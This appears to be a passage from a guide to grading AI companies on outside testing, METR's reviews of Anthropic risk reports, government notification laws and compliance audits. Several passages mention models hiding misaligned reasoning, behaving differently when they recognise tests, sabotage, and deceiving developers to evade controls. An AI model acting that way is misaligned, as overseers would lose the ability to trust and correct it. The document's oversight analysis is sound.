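| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK and US government institutes, and others | Versions without refusal training or filters; two to three weeks at most |
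| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off; two to three weeks at most |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Versions without refusal training or filters |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None; the company said it commissioned no such testing | Not applicable |

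For each danger that has a threshold, the grader should ask whether a qualified outsider tested for it on a version of the model that would show its full ability. Counting named outsiders would be a poor measure, though it would put Meta first and Anthropic last of the four companies that named any. Some of Meta's eight tested whether the model refuses harmful requests, and others helped with threat modelling and test design. That work is useful, but it doesn't measure how capable the model is once its safeguards fail. Anthropic's one tester covered both cyberattacks and misalignment.

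### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports have had the most sustained outside review of this kind, so they best show what it can achieve. METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026. The first two concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. The other three each covered one section of a broader report, either on misalignment or on the risk from AI taking over research and development (automated R&D).

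| Review | What METR reviewed | What METR saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, plus further written and spoken evidence | Risk is low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk is very low but not negligible; several subclaims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D section, February 2026 report | Extra non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Risk is very low, but the report does not adequately show it |
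| October 2026 | Misalignment section, August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk is probably low, but the report is far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D section, August 2026 report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold |

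METR agreed with Anthropic's bottom line about risk every time. A grader who recorded only that would miss most of what the reviews found.

In the first review, METR thought the evidence was clearly presented and reasonably complete. It objected to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks it meant. METR thought the model could in theory do much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, so the objection lowered its confidence only slightly. During the review, METR also asked for more evidence, and both sides revised their documents several times.

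By March 2026 the doubts had grown. METR mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect misalignment, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour the assessment had missed, suspected there was more, and recommended that Anthropic investigate further.

The May review is the most instructive for a grader because METR assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, the kind of error that replication would catch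 but a reader of the published summary could not. METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before then.

METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. METR had also said in March that it would be less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

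That evidence is good for judging whether the model is safe now, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can't show that the decision was well founded. If a company releases a model on a weak argument and no disaster follows, the company may have been right or only lucky. The grader should therefore look for a reviewer's opinion of the argument as it stood at the time of release.

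METR's reviews also varied a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

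This should worry a grader more than the word "low" suggests. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance won't last as models improve, and a review of the July models may not apply to those of the following spring.

### The acceleration threshold in autumn 2026

The November review concerned a threshold that Anthropic was close to, and the same question came up again in the company's own announcements within days. This review is the clearest example of what reviewers with non-public evidence can add.

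The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting it takes two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

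The public version of Anthropic's August risk report placed the company just short of the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's statements that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found "less conviction" behind that rating than before, because the best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further gains in the models' abilities.

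METR could compare this with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private text put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

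The public sentence may have been literally true, but it gave readers a clear negative where Anthropic saw a close call. Replicating the tests wouldn't have exposed this, because the numbers weren't wrong and an outside tester with only the model would have had nothing to compare. METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

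METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took its team 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

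METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. A short news report omits most of these qualifications. AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks in that sentence.

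Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the data on unreleased models made that reading untenable. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

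A reviewer of this threshold also has to check which rate of progress is supposed to double. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, shows how much this matters with a simple model in which progress in capabilities comes from growth in computing power and from better algorithms. If AI doubles the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two, and Cotra allows a range of two to three. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, its rate is proportional to √(L × C). With C held fixed, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour.

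On these assumptions, doubling researchers' speed falls far short of doubling overall progress. A company that says its research is "not yet twice as fast" could be far below the threshold or just beneath it, depending on whether "research" means the researchers' work or the resulting progress. A good review would make the company specify which meaning it intends.

Cotra herself thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A grader shouldn't count her view as a second independent review, because she relied on METR's public report and had not seen the redacted evidence.

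In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, it said that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models.

The dates don't establish that METR's review led to the result. Anthropic had raised the possibility before METR published, and it had more internal data than METR did. It also didn't concede METR's point about July. The policy counts a threshold as met if Anthropic either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic relied on what it expected, while METR's doubts were about what had already happened. The grader should record the two findings separately.

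The review's timing should lower the arrangement's grade. Anthropic published its report on 14 August, and METR's review of the R&D section came out on 5 November, almost 12 weeks later. By then METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The review corrected the public account of the July models, but only after they were no longer the latest.

### What triggers an outside review at Anthropic

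Anthropic's policy will partly determine whether there is another such review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that version 3.0 requires external review of risk reports "in certain circumstances". Beyond those, Anthropic set only an aim, saying it would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review.

The policy has other triggers that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic must explain what has changed since the last risk report when it releases a new model, and within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for the same explanation. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to existing danger (its "marginal risk"), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The Trust's approval is a useful check on management, but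 it is part of the company's own governance and shouldn't count towards the grade for outside review.

Anthropic has since changed these rules, so a grader needs the conditions in force on the date of the decision. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to how risk reports are governed and reviewed, and a new threshold for automated R&D. Version 3.0 had defined the earlier threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

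Mowshowitz sees little reason for the conditions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had defended them by arguing that external reviews are high-stakes and still experimental. Mowshowitz replied that a risk report doesn't have to coincide with a release and can't block one, so reviewing it wouldn't delay anything. Karnofsky regarded the inability to block a release as an advantage, because staff can write more candidly if their report won't stop a launch. Candour makes the reports more useful to reviewers, but if the company doesn't wait for the review, the findings may arrive after the decision they concern, as they did in 2026.

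Graders should first check who decides whether a company's trigger for outside review has occurred. If a policy requires outside review only after a model has crossed a danger threshold, a company that wrongly decides its model is below the threshold avoids the review that would have caught the mistake. A fixed review schedule avoids this problem, as does a trigger set well below the threshold, such as a test score that an outsider can verify.

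The grader can take the company's last few threshold determinations, including any that a model had not crossed the threshold, and write down what kind of review each received, what evidence the reviewers saw, what they thought of the argument, and whether they finished before the company acted. Full marks should require a review of the whole argument, backed by independent testing and completed in time to change the decision. Anthropic's record would earn substantial credit for depth and much less for timing. Comments on a test plan deserve only partial credit, because a company whose outside reviewers saw only the plan made the threshold decision alone.

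## Grading what a company must tell governments

A government can question a threshold decision only if it knows about the decision. The Seoul commitments give companies a lot of discretion over what they tell officials, so what a company must disclose depends on the wording of its framework and, increasingly, on the law.

### Taking a promise apart

A grader can check five parts of a promise to notify a government: the event that triggers the notice, the body that receives it, what the notice must contain, how soon the company must send it, and whether the company has committed to sending it or kept discretion. The table checks three companies' clauses for these parts. Stelling and colleagues quote the Anthropic and G42 clauses, and Google DeepMind supplied its own in answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

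| | Anthropic, 2025 policy | G42 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model needs stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard | None in the quoted words | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety |
| Recipient | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | The UAE government | "appropriate government authorities" |
| Content | That the model needs stronger protections | "more detailed information" | Types of information listed in the framework |
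| Deadline | None in the quoted words | None in the quoted words | None in the quoted words |
| Firm or discretionary | Firm | Firm | Discretionary ("we aim to share") |

Anthropic's clause has the best trigger. ASL-2 was the baseline set of safeguards in its 2025 policy, so the promise applied whenever a model was dangerous enough to need more. Anthropic would tell the government even if it was confident in its new safeguards, and the government could form its own view of them.

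Google DeepMind's trigger differs because the company must also judge that the risk is unmitigated. If it believes its safeguards work, the clause gives it no reason to tell anyone, even though a government would most want to check that belief. The clause also applies only where sharing would "facilitate safety of frontier AI". However, Google DeepMind is more specific than Anthropic was about what it might share.

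The missing deadlines matter because a company could tell the government a year late and still keep its word. Google DeepMind could fix most of these problems by adding a one-sentence commitment to send its test results and planned safeguards to the US and UK government AI institutes within 72 hours of deciding that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, whether or not it thinks it has dealt with the risk.

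### What the SaferAI scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 at 90% for information sharing, Amazon at 75%, Google DeepMind and Nvidia at 50%, and OpenAI at 10%. OpenAI mentioned working with governments and industry bodies but did not specify what it would share with them. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

The high scores are easy to overinterpret. The criterion covers what a company will share and with whom, so G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, could earn 90% without a clear trigger or deadline. The criterion also covers sharing with other companies. Amazon's 75% rests on "threat sharing with other providers and government agencies", which concerns the methods that attackers use. That sharing is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether Amazon would warn a government about one of its own models.

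SaferAI has a separate criterion for sharing evaluation results, which covers both publication and timely notice when a threshold is crossed. xAI scored 25% on this criterion because it said only that it "may" publish results and "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat.

Information sharing also has little weight in SaferAI's overall score. It makes up a third of the transparency category, which is 5% of risk governance, which is 25% of the total. A company could raise its information-sharing score from 0 to 100% and gain only about 0.4 percentage points overall. Graders who care about what governments learn would therefore do better to give notification its own criterion.

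### Whether the clauses are still there

The Future of Life Institute's Index is useful for checking whether companies have kept these 2025 promises, because it is more recent and has an indicator for government notification and incident reporting.

Google DeepMind has kept its clause. The Index traces it from version 2.0 of the framework to version 3.0, and the company quoted it in a survey response that also mentioned the newer version 3.1.

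Anthropic's position is less clear. The Index's entry doesn't mention the promise about ASL-2. It describes a separate document from February 2026, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how staff identify an incident, who takes charge, and how the company reports to authorities by the deadlines in California and EU law. That procedure is for incidents, and a model can cross a threshold without one. The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped its promise, but a grader should check the current policy for it before reusing the 90%. A grader should also check the current policies of G42 and Amazon, which the Index doesn't cover.

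OpenAI told the Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any external body when testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Yet it promptly published its first finding about Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for this under actual practice, but its survey answer gives no assurance that it would do the same next time.

Meta says it will give authorities a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate". The Index found no commitment from xAI, although the company's framework contains the "may notify" clause that Stelling and colleagues quote. Both assessments are defensible because the clause commits xAI to almost nothing, but such differences are easy to spot when graders quote the wording they relied on.

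### Warnings, incidents and routine documents

Companies send governments three kinds of information. A notice that a model has crossed a threshold is a warning, sent before anyone has been hurt, when officials may still have time to test the model or prepare defences. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Routine documents, such as a copy of the framework or a quarterly summary, are sent whether or not there is anything new to report.

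A grader should mark these separately, because a company can do one well and neglect the others. Sending a regulator a 200-page report at every release is good routine practice, but it doesn't replace a phone call about an unreleased model that can hack into power stations. The Institute designed its survey question well in this respect, since it asked about notice "even if the model will not be released".

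Agreements between companies also need a separate entry, because sharing information with each other may help companies protect themselves but doesn't inform a government. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum confirmed in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it didn't specify which firms had shared what.

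### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can also show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

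In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out its reporting duties. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
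| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Routine documents | The framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the market | A summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months | The same |
| Changes to the three-month schedule | Not applicable | The developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office | The office must agree |
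| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The shortest EU reporting deadline, two days, applies when a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The company must then update the AI Office every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has also tried to make companies less afraid to report. It has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

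California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because reasonable belief is enough, a company can't extend New York's deadline by delaying its decision about whether an incident occurred.

Both states also require publication. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A large developer that made a material change without giving public reasons, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, would now break California law. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement.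 The law allows redactions on certain grounds and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, call New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical. But the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is worded slightly more strictly. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it.

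### What the incident rules leave out

Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. Developers must report only one kind of incident even if no one is hurt, which is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

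Crossing a danger threshold in testing therefore does not by itself count as an incident in either state, so OpenAI's finding about Astra in August 2026 would not have counted. State officials would learn of such a result from the report that accompanies a release or, if staff were already using the model, from the next quarterly summary, which could be three months away. In the EU, the report on each model should reveal a crossed threshold before release, but the duty to report applies to models put on the market, so it may not cover one that stays inside the company.

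Voluntary promises still matter because they can cover the case that the state incident rules miss, as Anthropic's 2025 clause did. A grader should give substantial credit for any current promise that does the same.

### Why officials may see more than the public

Publishing some details, such as how someone bypassed a safeguard against bioweapons, would help attackers. But officials can use the same details to warn hospitals or look for similar attacks on other companies' models. It therefore makes sense for a company to tell governments more than it tells the public, though less than its own staff know. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what the EU's AI Office receives.

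One objection is that the officials may not understand the reports they receive. California's reports go to an emergency services agency and New York's to a financial regulator, neither of which is an obvious place to find specialists in AI evaluation. The states' reporting forms also have to cover only the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. With so little information, an official could struggle to tell a real loss of control from an ordinary software fault. Both offices can pass reports to other agencies, which helps, and a company can help further by also notifying a government body that tests AI models.

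Leaks are another worry, since an office that collects accounts of how frontier models got around their controls would interest foreign spies. For internal-use reports, California requires "all necessary precautions" and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. New York requires "all reasonable precautions". Companies can also reduce the risk by, for example, warning officials that a safeguard has failed without including the exact prompt that defeated it.

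The hardest objection to answer is that the public can't check what officials do with the reports. The news organisation CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions California's legislators receive may have passages removed to protect trade secrets. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not to act on them. The office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, a summary vague enough to protect their identities may not reveal much.

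This secrecy makes grading difficult because a company that has had no incidents looks the same from outside as one that failed to report them. A company could solve much of this problem by publishing a log of its notices, with the date, type and recipient of each but not the contents. If there is no log, the grader can score the company's promise to report incidents but should record whether it keeps that promise as unknown.

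### Should a promise count if the law already requires it?

If a company's framework says it will report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, the company has promised only what the law already requires. There are reasonable arguments for and against giving it credit for that.

The argument for giving credit for legally required reporting is that it protects the public as well as voluntary reporting does. A legal duty is also harder to escape, since a company can quickly rewrite its own framework but can't rewrite a statute. If legal duties earned no credit, a company under strict laws could score below one that volunteered to do the same things under lax laws. Repeating a legal duty can also be useful. Anthropic's compliance document specifies who takes charge of an incident, and Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates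 its own framework.

The argument against giving a company credit for restating its legal reporting duties is that those duties apply whether or not the company writes them down. Every company under the same law would also get the same mark. Worse, a company could replace a stronger voluntary promise with a citation of the statute and keep its score, even though governments would then learn less about dangerous models.

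The Index shows how awkward it can be to grade companies on reporting that the law requires. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, its evidence on notification consists of Chinese rules that require providers to report unlawful content and misuse. These rules are not directly about catastrophic risk, and the companies did not choose them. The Institute acknowledges that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment".

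How much credit a company should get for telling governments what the law requires depends on the purpose of the grade. A grade for how well informed governments are should count legally required disclosures in full, while a grade for how responsibly companies behave should count only what goes beyond them. If there is room for both, they should be separate marks.

If a company gets only one grade for what it tells governments, meeting the legal minimum should earn a middling one, perhaps a C. Companies that the law covers should get that grade whether or not their frameworks repeat the legal duty, unless there is evidence that they broke the law. Higher grades should require more, such as prompt notice of crossed thresholds, reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt, or notices to governments that don't legally require them. The grader also has to date the comparison, because a promise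 to report incidents within 72 hours goes well beyond California's rule but will only match New York's from 1 January 2027.

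## Grading independent audits of whether a company follows its framework

A government can't tell from a company's framework and risk summaries whether staff follow the framework. To find out, someone independent has to examine how the company works. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how to do this in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, in enough detail that a grader can use the paper as a checklist.

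Independent reviews would probably improve compliance as well as measure it. Studies of auditing in other fields have found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior management. Reviews might also ease competitive pressure. Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have deployed, so each has a reason to want evidence that its rivals keep their promises.

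### Six choices in designing a review

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a review into six choices and suggest three levels of ambition for each.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
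| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review happened | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share details privately |
| Response to failure | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
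| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have good reputations and long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but they are small and had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Consulting firms don't usually offer structured compliance reviews, specialist AI auditors mostly work on applications built on top of models, and security auditors may know little about how a company governs itself. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and attorney-client privilege can protect what they find, though a company could also use it to keep the findings from the public. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour a mixed team for all but the simplest reviews, with one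 firm clearly in charge so that no firm can blame another for a missed problem.

What the team can discover depends on which sources it uses. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show whether it has set up the steps it promised. Reviewers need operational sources to learn whether staff follow those steps, so they interview people, sit in on meetings and trace a piece of work from start to finish. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the reviewers' own tests of live systems. A reviewer who checked the monitoring logs might have caught the 11-month lapse in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, which board minutes alone would probably not have revealed. Deeper access costs more and increases the risk of leaks.

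Reviewers can assess compliance in three ways. They can grade each commitment as written, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. They can check controls one by one, where a control is a specific policy, process or technical measure. Or they can use a process maturity framework, the most elaborate method, which rates each process on a scale, often from one to five, and compares the rating with a target. Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels of performance when only one of them marks compliance.

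If the results of an audit are kept secret, staff may speak more openly, and the company has less to fear from a bad result. In the nuclear industry's peer reviews, the findings are confidential, but a power plant can announce that a review took place. But such an announcement gives outsiders very little assurance, so it should earn few marks. A published summary is much more useful, especially if the reviewer writes it, since readers may suspect a company of leaving out the worst findings.

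A company also has to decide what it will do if it fails the review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that it specify beforehand which actions it would delay, such as releasing a model, and which areas it would have to fix first. If it delays nothing, staff have less reason to fix problems. But even the comprehensive version doesn't require full compliance before the company goes ahead, because a company under that much pressure might rush through poor fixes or turn against reviews altogether.

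A company that can commission independent reviews whenever it likes can wait until it expects a good result. Annual reviews prevent this, though staff may be on their best behaviour when the reviewers are due. Tying reviews to model releases would encourage that good behaviour when it is most useful, but companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a launch, and problems could grow unnoticed between releases. An annual reviewer also has to keep track of changing rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, so the reviewer would have to judge each action by the version in force at the time.

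These choices depend on one another. An evaluation firm adds little if it is hired only to read organisation charts, and a reviewer assigned a full set of controls can't check them without the necessary records. A grader should identify the choice that most limits the review before giving credit for the others.

### From a commitment to a finding

Suppose that a company's framework commits it to keeping its safety case accurate after deployment. A reviewer can't easily measure "accurate", so the company, or a firm it hires, first turns the commitment into controls. Homewood and colleagues offer five for this objective, each with a yes-or-no answer:

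- Two team members are responsible for monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The company reviews its threat model every quarter.
- The team meets to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls, which in this invented case are the first, fourth and fifth. The organisation chart names two monitors, and both confirm in interviews that they do the job, so the answer is yes. The company produces four dated threat-model reviews for the year, so the answer is again yes. It made 12 releases that year, so the reviewer picks four at random and asks for the minutes of the meetings that followed. The company has minutes for three. Staff say they discussed the other release informally, but they have no record of the discussion, so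 the answer to the fifth control is no.

The finding might read:

> The company did not fully meet its commitment to keep the safety case accurate. We tested three of five controls and found two in place. The company could not show that it held a safety-case meeting after its May release. That release gave the model access to users' email, which the safety case does not mention. We recommend that the company assess this access within 30 days and keep minutes of all future meetings. We checked four of 12 releases. We did not test the other two controls or assess the rest of the safety case.

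The last two sentences of the finding matter because a small sample can miss a problem. If the company had skipped two of its 12 meetings, a random sample of four releases would have missed both about 42% of the time, and a sample of eight about 9% of the time. A grader who reads that a reviewer "found no deviations" should look for the sample size.

Passing every control wouldn't prove the safety case was accurate either. The team could hold all 12 meetings and overlook the same mistake at each one. Because the company may write the controls itself, it could also choose ones it already meets. A good report would list the controls so readers can judge whether they fit the commitment.

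### Commitments that a company can't break

Some commitments can't be turned into useful controls. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards, so it would comply whether or not it consulted any experts. OpenAI created a different problem in its first Preparedness Framework by calling its risk thresholds "speculative" and not specifying how it expected to keep refining them. A reviewer might therefore not know which threshold had applied to a given model.

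Commitments that are too loose to break can make a company's results look much better than they are. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, 25 of which are that loose, and the company breaks five of the other 15. Its reviewer could report that it met 35 out of 40, or 88%, even though it kept only 10 of the 15 it could have broken, or 67%. The company could raise its score the next year by loosening a few more commitments, for example by changing "will" to "may".

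The reviewer can avoid this by marking such commitments "cannot be assessed" and leaving them out of the total. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out which commitments need a clearer definition, and that companies replace optional clauses with conditional ones. Anthropic, for instance, could have specified the conditions under which it would consult experts. If a company publishes only an overall pass, the grader can count the commitments in the framework that the company could have failed.

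### What companies have promised

Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues name two, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to third-party audits of its security controls. Checks by companies' own auditors were also scarce, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit.

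OpenAI's promise should earn less credit than the other two. An audit of its security controls can show whether they work, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a model before release, as the framework requires. A certificate for a general security standard is even less like a compliance review. Anthropic holds one for ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic follows its own framework.

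In July 2026, Anthropic's policy still included a promise to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether the company had kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two examples of procedural commitments from the first version of the policy: appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, and updating the policy regularly. Version 3.4 doesn't list which commitments count as the main ones. The table shows what a review could establish about four that are likely to count.

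| Commitment in version 3.4 | What a procedural review could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Whether the reports came out on time | Whether they were right about the risk |
| Have the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report | Whether both approved it | Whether they had good reasons to |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | How many received it | Whether anyone examined it critically |
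| Promptly investigate staff reports of noncompliance | Whether the company opened and documented each case | Whether staff felt safe enough to report |

For example, Anthropic could have met every commitment in the table, and METR would still have found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found this by examining the evidence and the reasoning.

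It isn't clear whether a procedural review would cover failures like the one with the classifiers. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards consistent with its risk reports, or to track and report the differences. If the reviewer treats this as a procedural commitment, the review could check whether the safeguards were running. Otherwise, the company could pass with a safeguard switched off. A grader should therefore ask for the reviewer's terms of engagement, or at least a list of the commitments the review covered.

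A procedural review is still worth having. A company that can't publish its reports on time or record who approved them probably has worse problems elsewhere, and an outsider can check these things without settling difficult scientific questions. But a procedural review alone should earn at most a middling grade. A company can earn a higher one by also having outsiders review the substance of its risk reports, as Anthropic has done with METR.

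### Has anyone completed a review?

Anthropic's public log of developments in its policy listed no completed third-party review as of 1 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A limited web search also found no published compliance review of any company's framework, though this doesn't show that none exists. Anthropic promises to commission reviews but doesn't promise to publish them, so it may have received one and kept it private. A grader should ask Anthropic and G42 directly, and should record their practice as unknown until one of them produces a report.

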